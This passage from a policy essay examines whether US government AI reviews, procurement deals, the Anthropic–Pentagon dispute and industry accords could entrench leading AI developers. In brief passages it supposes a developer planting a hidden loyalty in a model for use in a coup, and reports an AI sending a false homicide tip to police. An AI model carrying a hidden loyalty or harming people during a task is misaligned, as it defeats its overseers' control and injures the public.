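A company that submits a model for review needs people to prepare it, answer the testers' questions and fix what they find. Much of this work takes about the same effort whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If it costs $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends

$20 million / $50,000 million = 0.04%

of its revenue on compliance. A developer with revenue of $100 million spends

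$20 million / $100 million = 20%

As a share of revenue, the smaller company's burden is 500 times as large. A 20% charge could easily turn a profit into a loss or lead investors to put their money elsewhere.

The $20 million is an illustration, because no developer has published what a review costs. It may well be too high, since CAISI's entire operating budget is $15 million a year, but a developer would also have to pay for compute, security and any changes that the testers recommend.

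Revenue may also be the wrong thing to compare it with. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier has to spend billions on compute before it has much revenue at all. In the entry model from the section on compute, a market worth $400 billion with a fixed cost of $10 billion has room for

√(400/10) − 1 ≈ 5.32

firms. Adding $20 million to the fixed cost changes this to

√(400/10.02) − 1 ≈ 5.32

The two figures differ only in the third decimal place, and both round down to five. Compliance would have to cost more than $1.1 billion to push out one firm. The economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed was right about companies of this size.

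Compliance could be a serious obstacle for a developer that reaches a dangerous level of capability cheaply. Whether the rules apply to such a developer depends on how officials move the threshold. In the earlier illustration, better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $50 million in two years. If the NSA kept its threshold at a fixed level of hacking skill, developers with $50 million budgets would eventually cross it, and spending $20 million a year on compliance would be a heavy expense for them. If the framework covered only the state of the art, the threshold would rise with the best models, and the rules would not apply to these developers. Nobody can tell from public documents which will happen, because the threshold is secret.

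Delay also costs money, but this cost grows with the size of the business. If a new model would earn one developer an extra $500 million a month and another $5 million, a 30-day review costs the larger developer a hundred times as much. The delay hurts the smaller developer more only if it is short of cash and needs the launch to pay its staff or attract investors.

### Government review as a seal of approval

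Banks and hospitals can't easily test a frontier model for dangerous flaws. If they knew the government had reviewed one model and not another, they might buy the reviewed one to be safe. This would protect incumbents only if buyers found out which models officials had reviewed, cared about the review, and had few reviewed models to choose from.

De Mooy expects that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them say their models had completed the 30-day review. Hurel argues that giving the US government early access can act as "a moat and a procurement advantage". Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider skipping the review risky, particularly if someone later raises a safety concern. If something went wrong, a company that had refused would have to explain why to both customers and officials.

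These statements describe what companies and buyers might do, and no customer is publicly known to have rejected a model because the government had not reviewed it. The administration has also made the seal less useful by publishing so little. It denied having cleared GPT-5.6, and officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, so a buyer has no official result to look up. Some of this could change if customers began to expect the joint commitment on frontier AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) presents it as a path toward a self-regulation standard.

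So far, government attention may have frightened as many buyers as it has reassured. De Mooy notes that when Anthropic shut off its models in June, universities, health systems and banks learned that a government decision could cut off an essential supplier without warning. A cautious buyer might then choose a model it could run on its own computers. In that case, the government would have weakened a leading developer's reputation as a safe choice.

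### A head start for trusted partners

Organisations that get a powerful model early can find security flaws in their own software before criminals do, write programs faster or offer customers something new, while their competitors wait for access. This head start matters if the wait is long enough and if they can keep what they gain after everyone else has access.

Officials help decide who gets this advantage. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes power over access shifting from technology companies to the government. De Mooy reports that by early August about 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and that no one had published the criteria for choosing them. She worries that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

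OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly 13 days after its limited preview. Few companies could build a lasting lead in that time, although a security firm might win some contracts. Early access to Mythos is more likely to create a lasting lead, because Anthropic announced the model in April and has kept it to selected organisations. But Anthropic began restricting Mythos before the government had any framework. Developers have been giving partners early access since at least 2019, when OpenAI shared versions of GPT-2 with selected partners before publishing the whole model. Some of the advantage from early access would therefore exist without any government involvement.

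Restricting access to a model mostly hurts the partners' competitors. If one bank gets access to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, and another doesn't, the second bank has a grievance, but it is no harder to start a rival to Anthropic. A new AI developer would be hurt if early users built their systems around Mythos and then found it too expensive to switch, or if the partners included competing AI developers, who could use the model in their research while the new developer could not.

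However, one instruction in the order could spread the benefit. The Department of Homeland Security must help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If many of these organisations got access, being on the list of partners would be much less of a privilege. How many of them are among the 100 or so partners is not public.

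### What Europe's data protection law did to website suppliers

No one has yet measured how frontier AI reviews affect competition, but economists have studied other rules that applied to companies of all sizes. One study shows that customers can quickly turn to the biggest suppliers when a legal risk appears.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined how it changed the market for web technology, the outside services that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. They listed the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, then used a program to open the home pages of more than 27,000 sites as if from France and record which suppliers each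 page contacted. The program ran once in the two days before the GDPR took effect and 13 times afterwards, up to early December.

Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Small suppliers lost the most. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose 17% for the whole market, from 146 to 171. In advertising, where regulators had been most critical, it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising supplier, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues found that without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly.

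By the end of 2018, the HHI for the whole market had returned to its old level, and sites were using as many suppliers as before. Of the four largest supplier categories, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the law, by 6.3%.

Johnson and colleagues trust the early results more than the later ones. They had no group of websites that the law left untouched, so they could only compare the same sites before and after the deadline. Three-quarters of the drop in suppliers came within days of the deadline, which makes the law the most likely cause. Over the following months, other changes in the industry could have affected the figures. Regulators also imposed no fines on this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they had stopped worrying about fines.

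The study is most relevant to the idea of a seal of approval. The websites chose which suppliers to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred large ones because those offered a better product or a lower legal risk. Customers of AI companies could behave similarly. The GDPR was a public law, adopted two years before its deadline, and the market still became more concentrated. Publishing the AI framework would let everyone read the rules, but it might not stop nervous buyers from choosing the largest companies.

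The advertising market is very different from frontier AI, however. It had 165 suppliers and a low HHI, and the average website used more than four of them and could drop one fairly easily. Frontier AI has about five developers. The GDPR applied to both suppliers and websites, with heavy fines, whereas the AI framework is voluntary and covers only a few models. The study is good evidence that regulation can favour large suppliers within days, but it also gives reason not to assume that the effect is permanent.

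### The burden on the leaders

The framework puts most of its restrictions on the leading companies, which is a reason to doubt that it protects them. The executive order makes participation voluntary and disclaims licensing. A writer for Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. On this view, a newcomer that finds the review too expensive can release its model without it.

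It may not feel free to do so after what happened to Anthropic, whose models went offline under export law rather than the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that episode an implicit threat to every future frontier model. But the government used the threat against leading companies and has not publicly done anything similar to a small one.

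Small developers may never have to decide. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and thought that even Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open-weight models were exempt, citing three people familiar with the policy. Not knowing a procedure can't put an open-source company at much of a disadvantage if the procedure doesn't apply to it. The signatories' argument is more convincing for a newcomer with a closed model close to the frontier, the kind of company most able to challenge the leaders.

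Exempt developers could even gain from the delays imposed on others. For example, the best open-weight model might be six months behind the best closed one. If a 30-day review and then two weeks of exclusive use by trusted partners delayed the closed model's public release, the gap for ordinary customers would shrink to about four and a half months. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

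But this calculation exaggerates what the followers would gain. A delayed release costs the leader sales, but it doesn't stop the leader from training its next model. Followers also learn from the leaders' public models, some by training on those models' answers, so a delay would make them wait longer for a new model to learn from. And a developer that would have spent the 30 days on its own safety tests loses little by sharing them with the government.

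In an analysis for RUSI, Hurel places the danger of capture on the government's side. She expects three consequences when officials treat access to frontier models as a matter of national security, including fragmentation and exclusion. Access becomes fragmented because each developer and government sets its own levels, and those who are refused have no published criteria to appeal to. She contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out when the AI Office can demand access to a model. Exclusion means that countries other than the United States could lose access overnight, which she expects to push them toward using open-weight models or building their own.

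The third consequence she describes is that the state captures the companies. Each developer negotiates alone, so officials can pressure one at a time and influence what it sells. Anthropic had little room to refuse after the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which a president holds back one company's model but lets a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested, release its own.

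A company that gained from such treatment might become entrenched, but its position would depend on the president's continued favour. Stigler's airlines were more secure because the board kept newcomers out year after year. The leading AI developers had no such protection in June 2026, but that could change as they get used to the review process. Once a firm has learned how to get through a review it disliked, it can come to welcome the review as an obstacle for newcomers.

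### What would count as evidence of entrenchment

Several facts in the argument are now on record, including who saw the framework and roughly how many organisations got early access. The harm to competitors is still a prediction, and testing each part of it would require different data.

| How rivals could suffer | Observed | Predicted | Data that would test the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rules | Leading companies have seen terms that most smaller ones haven't | Outsiders lose time or have to rework their models | Length of reviews for newcomers and for companies with experience of them |
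| Tests that suit insiders | Officials designed the process with developers | Equally safe models fail because they work differently | Test criteria, and independent tests of models that officials turned back |
| Fixed compliance costs | No published figures | Smaller developers give up on models that the rules would cover | Compliance spending by size of company, and abandoned projects |
| A seal of approval | Executives think it risky to skip a review | Buyers reject models without one | Purchasing and insurance terms, and sales before and after a review |
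| Early access | About 100 organisations, chosen by unpublished criteria | Partners keep customers they won during the head start | Growth of partners and of similar companies that had to wait |

High market shares alone would not show that the deals entrenched anyone, because the same three companies could lead for years by having the most compute. It would be better to compare newcomers inside and outside the government's process that have enough money and chips to compete. If those outside kept losing customers to equally good models inside it, the process would be a likely cause. If the leaders changed places often, or a newcomer overtook them despite the reviews, that would weaken the claim of entrenchment.

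There are only about five frontier developers, so statistics may never settle the matter, and documents could be more useful. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, has sued the administration under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The Next Web suggests a quicker check, seeing whether officials brief the open-source developers they left out. If they did, and those developers found nothing in the framework that would have changed their plans, the complaint about secret rules would be much weaker.

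## How government contracts could favour a few suppliers

The government also buys AI, mostly from the developers whose models it tests. A contract gives a company money from a very large customer and access to officials. If agencies find their first suppliers hard to replace, the companies that won contracts in 2025 could keep winning them even after a rival has built something better.

### How a purchase can lock in a supplier

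A company that wants classified work first needs a security clearance, and a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. This is hard to arrange for a company with no government customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, records that Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. That is a long time in a market where, as the OECD found, a developer typically stays on the price-performance frontier for only a few months. In June 2025 Anthropic's model Claude also passed the strictest cloud security checks for unclassified government work.

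The model then has to run on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet. The developer or a cloud company has to install a copy there, and the military tests it before use. Claude reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, so a newcomer may also need a partner that already has data centres cleared for classified work.

Once the model is running, people build tools around it. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the military's AI platform. In five months they had set up hundreds of thousands of agents, programs that carry out tasks with a model's help. Anyone who replaced the model an agent uses would have to check that the agent still worked.

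Experience helps in the next competition too, because federal buyers usually consider how well a bidder performed on earlier contracts. By law, they can't mark a bidder down for having no record, but a bidder rated neutral can still lose to one rated excellent. The law also lets officials give a supplier a production contract without inviting other bids if they chose that supplier competitively to build a prototype and the prototype succeeds. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award was for a prototype.

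Private customers may also see a Pentagon contract as an endorsement, as they might see a government review. The contract would be better publicity, because the Pentagon announces its suppliers, while officials publish little about their reviews.

A short calculation shows how much these obstacles could be worth to the current supplier. Suppose that changing suppliers costs an agency *S* once, for retraining, new software and fresh security checks, and that it expects to use the replacement for *T* years. Switching to an equally good rival saves money only if the rival is cheaper by more than

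S/T

a year. If *S* is $6 million and *T* is three years, the current supplier can charge up to $2 million a year more than its rival and keep the contract.

But *S* should include only the costs that the agency would avoid by staying. Unlike an update to ordinary software, a new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it again. If the agency would spend $4 million of the $6 million on upgrading to the same supplier's next model anyway, leaving costs only $2 million more, and the supplier can charge only about $670,000 a year extra. So AI models may lock customers in less than older software did.

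### What the government has bought

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the first large awards to frontier developers on 14 July 2025. In the following weeks, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, began arranging a series of nearly free offers to agencies under its OneGov programme. GSA (2025) called the OpenAI agreement the first of its kind, and similar agreements with Google and xAI followed. The latest prices come from GSA's list.

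| Date | Buyer | Suppliers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Ceiling of $200 million each |
| August and September 2025 | GSA | OpenAI, Google, xAI | $1, $0.47 and $0.42 per agency |
| May 2026 | Pentagon | SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Use on classified networks, with no sums given |
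| Current GSA offers, late 2026 | GSA | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 50% off usage until December 2028, 40% off until January 2029, and $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

A ceiling is the most that officials may spend under an agreement, and they can spend far less. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the ceiling, when it signed its agreement with OpenAI. Nobody has published how much the Pentagon has spent under the four agreements since then.

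Even the full amounts would be small for these companies. Anthropic's two-year agreement could have brought in an average of $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's estimated 2025 revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $200 million in less than two days. If OpenAI had received its entire $200 million in 2025, it would have made up 1.5% of that year's revenue.

The civilian offers brought in almost no revenue. If 400 agencies had each paid OpenAI $1, it would have earned $400. In September 2026, GSA estimated that its AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measured the savings against normal prices, and agencies would have paid those prices, the companies gave up roughly $1.4 billion in revenue.

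A company might give this much away to get employees used to its product, or to win goodwill in Washington. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, observed that such prices had almost eliminated the barrier to entry for agencies that wanted advanced AI. But they could raise the barrier for competing suppliers, because a start-up can't undercut an offer of 47 cents, while Google can pay for it out of its profits from search.

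Two of the suppliers have since begun to charge by use. GSA signed a new agreement with OpenAI in September 2026, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a similar one with Anthropic the following month. One would expect this from companies that gave a product away to win customers. However, neither agreement requires agencies to buy a minimum amount, so they can stop at any time. Google's price also limits what the others can charge. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google had extended its deal in November, just after the previous one ran out. If agencies keep paying OpenAI and Anthropic when an equally good model from Google costs 47 cents, that would be fairly good evidence of lock-in.

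The direct income from these contracts is too small to entrench any company. If the contracts affect competition, they do so through the clearances, habits and reputation that come with them, and the government can take some of these away.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military asked the model to do.

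In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment, and officials asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include this permission. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

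Two civil liberties groups supported the point about surveillance in a brief to the appeals court. They argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). If they are right, a contract that permits all lawful uses permits a great deal of AI surveillance.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the whole government from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in San Francisco, noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

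Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within about a day.

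In 2010, Congress created the power to designate supply-chain risks, to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under that law and a separate one from 2018. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

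Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they came to different conclusions.

In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

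The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, saying it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

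On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

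For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but it can't enforce the wider boycott. Trump's ban on civilian use is also blocked. GSA expanded its discount deal with Anthropic on 27 October, a month after the appeals court let the Pentagon treat the company as a security risk.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how much official approval is worth. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most Anthropic could have earned in an average year from its Pentagon agreement. The estimate is Anthropic's own. Much of the loss would also have come from Hegseth's boycott,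 so the estimate is better evidence of the government's power to punish a company than of the commercial value of a good reference.

The government turned out to depend on Anthropic as well. Trade associations told Lin's court that the measures had badly disrupted contractors' work and that some contractors would have to re-engineer products that had Claude built in. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the model. In April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it, even though the agency is part of the department that had designated the company a risk.

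### Who would control whom?

The dispute strengthened two opposite fears. Some people worry that the state will become captive to its AI suppliers, while others worry that a government will gain control of frontier AI by rewarding companies that comply.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, put the first of these fears well. He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but it can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for how the country fights. Michael also recalled Anthropic proposing that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. If his account is accurate, a general would understandably object.

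However, a supplier may not be able to switch off a model that the military has installed. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't access, change or shut down Claude once it is on military systems. The supplier has more leverage later, when the model is out of date and the Pentagon wants the next one. If no other company could replace it, the supplier could then ask for a higher price, or for terms officials would otherwise refuse.

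The military would have even less control if it could not tell what it had bought. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, and the same is true of its competitors' models. A developer that had built a hidden loyalty into its model would not need a contract clause or remote access to control it, and could use that control in a coup. Dependence could also lead to a coup, more slowly, if officials began to rely on one company's systems for advice about whether to replace that company.

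The opposite fear is that officials will use contracts to decide how developers behave. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited reports that Pentagon officials hoped their eight new agreements would pressure Anthropic to drop its objections. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and the Pentagon has not published their other terms. Warren asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that officials had refused Anthropic. If any had, this would strengthen the suspicion that the government was rewarding loyalty as well as buying what it needed.

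Such pressure could make a presidential coup easier, because a developer that wanted to keep the government's business might stop objecting to dangerous uses. The clause removes a limit that a company had set and leaves officials to decide what is lawful, at least until a court rules otherwise. It does not itself create AI loyal to one leader, since it covers only lawful uses. Nobody outside the government can check whether the eight agreements also require models to refuse illegal orders, a safeguard close to Cotra's proposal that models obey the law.

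Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, doubts that contracts give the government much control. He calls them its "crudest lever" and notes that the leading developers can do without them. The revenue figures support him, since a threat to withdraw $100 million a year should matter little to a company that earns that much in a day. Hegseth's order was a serious threat because it also applied to Anthropic's private customers, and Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to extend it to them.

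Companies might still give in to avoid the trouble. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Several trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that AI companies already kept the national security establishment informed and released fairly safe products because they expected stricter regulation otherwise. He thinks this informal system had worked relatively well and that the two sides should have settled their dispute in private. If they had, the public might never have learned which limits the Pentagon wanted to remove.

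Having more suppliers makes the government less dependent on any of them, but it also makes each supplier easier to pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. If Claude had been the only adequate model, he would have had to bargain harder or try to compel the company. Competition among suppliers therefore protects the state well against a company that wants to dictate to it, but does little to stop officials who want to misuse AI. Only the companies' willingness to refuse the same things, or a law that binds the buyer, would do much to stop those officials.

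### Whether new suppliers can break in

The simplest reason to doubt lock-in is that the government has not settled on one supplier. The Pentagon made four awards in 2025 and eight agreements in 2026, and promised in May to build its systems so that it "prevents AI vendor lock". The civilian deals that GSA lists all end by early 2029. Models are also fairly interchangeable, as the partner showed when it replaced Claude, although the trade associations' account suggests that replacing one quickly can be expensive.

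The eight companies include at least one newcomer, Reflection, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a newer start-up backed by Nvidia. It had not publicly released any model by July, so a long record was evidently not essential. But Warren wanted to know how the Pentagon had chosen it. Selecting an unproven company for its promising technology is good for competition, but selecting it for its connections would show how officials can create favourites of their own.

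Smaller companies have waited longer for civilian contracts. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reported that deal in October 2026, more than a year after OpenAI's. The company is known for a computing platform, so it is not obviously a competitor to the frontier developers. Open-weight models, which an agency could run without depending on their developer, may also face a new obstacle. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to a proposed GSA contract clause, partly because it could exclude open-source AI.

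Military satellite launch is an older market in which the dominant supplier lost its lead. From 2006 United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, launched nearly all of the US military's large satellites. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete, received certification for its Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and won its first contract for these launches in 2016. By 2025 it had become the leading supplier, and that year the Space Force assigned it 28 of 54 planned missions, worth $5.9 billion out of $13.7 billion. Clearances and past performance did not keep United Launch Alliance ahead permanently, but SpaceX was much cheaper, already had NASA contracts and could afford to sue its future customer.

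The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing was less encouraging for newcomers. In 2019 it chose Microsoft as the only supplier for a ten-year contract worth up to $10 billion, passing over Amazon, which had built a cloud for the CIA and was widely seen as the favourite. Amazon challenged the decision in court. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and the next year divided its successor, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which could compete for each order. But all four were already among the largest technology companies in the world, and they are also on the Pentagon's list of AI suppliers for classified networks.

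## Industry bodies, licences and agreements among the companies

Officials decide who gets a government contract or early access to a model. The leading companies could also protect themselves through rules they propose to Congress or agree on with one another. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. In September, their companies signed a joint pledge at the White House. AI companies have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together.

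### Three plans for a regulator

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans by the institution each is modelled on. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, the private, industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, which a federal agency supervises. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a US-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

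| | Amodei's federal agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's international forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The government, for four kinds of risk | The body itself, under federal oversight | A forum led by the United States |
| Who pays | Open: taxpayers if an agency does the testing, probably developers if private firms do | The industry | Open: the IAEA lives mainly on contributions from member states |
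| Who can be refused | Developers of large models that pose an unacceptable risk | Nobody at first, later perhaps any frontier model without approval | Companies and whole countries without certification |
| What a newcomer would face | Compulsory tests once its model crosses a compute threshold | Standards that its biggest competitors help pay for | Certification of the company and of its home country |

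Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory tests by a qualified third party for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four dangers and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

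A new company would face no tests until it crossed the threshold, and would then take the same tests as Anthropic. If the criteria were public, that would be fairer than the unpublished framework. But if Congress set the threshold as a fixed number of arithmetic operations, the cost of crossing it would fall by about a third every year as chips improved, and smaller companies would gradually come under rules meant for the largest ones.

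The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything, so it lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. This practice drew heavy criticism after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency as small as CAISI would probably rely on the leading developers in much the same way.

The body Hassabis proposes would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model. The companies paying for the body might also steer it against newcomers. Something similar happened in 1980, when a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many American states adopted as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian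 Head* (1988) that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law. A small AI developer with an unusual safety method could be shut out in the same way, unless the federal supervisors knew enough to notice.

Altman's forum could impose the harshest penalty, because it would use access to frontier models and to markets as leverage. Newcomers often build on the leading models or learn from them, so a company without certification could lose suppliers as well as customers. A company's access would also depend on its government, so a French developer could presumably meet every safety standard and still lose access if France fell out with the forum.

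All three men want to regulate only the few models powerful enough to create catastrophic or strategic risks, so most start-ups would be exempt. But Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. A new company trying to reach the frontier would have to build all of this while paying for its compute.

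OpenAI has also made a domestic proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which Khan (2026) annotated for the Institute for Security and Technology. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release but leave the final decision to the developer. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, which would help a newcomer waiting behind larger companies. But OpenAI also wants federal agencies to refuse frontier systems that have no recognised safety evaluation, so a newcomer still waiting for one could sell to the public but not to those agencies.

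### The White House accord of 29 September

While Congress considers such plans, the companies have promised to police themselves. President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

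1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
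4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that some of the promised measures were already company practice. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the task as complete.

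A pledge like this can't stop anybody from selling a model. It doesn't bind companies that didn't sign. Signatories could meet it easily, because auditors only have to find that a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company largely decides what the controls are intended to do.

It could still become a barrier if customers, insurers or investors began to demand the four layers. A start-up would then have to hire an outside auditor and add independent directors to a board that may consist of its founders and investors. An early sign of interest came within six weeks, when the accounting firm EY published advice for company directors, Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). But EY sells audits and advice, so it has an incentive to encourage demand, and no buyer is publicly known to have turned down a developer for lacking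 the four layers.

The regular meetings could matter more for newcomers. If the signatories write the updated standards and Congress later copies them into law, the rules will probably suit the methods that Google or Anthropic already uses. The steel companies' vote likewise mattered because states turned a private code into law.

Officials can also start treating voluntary promises as obligatory. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call this a striking claim of federal authority, coming just weeks after Trump had endorsed self-regulation.

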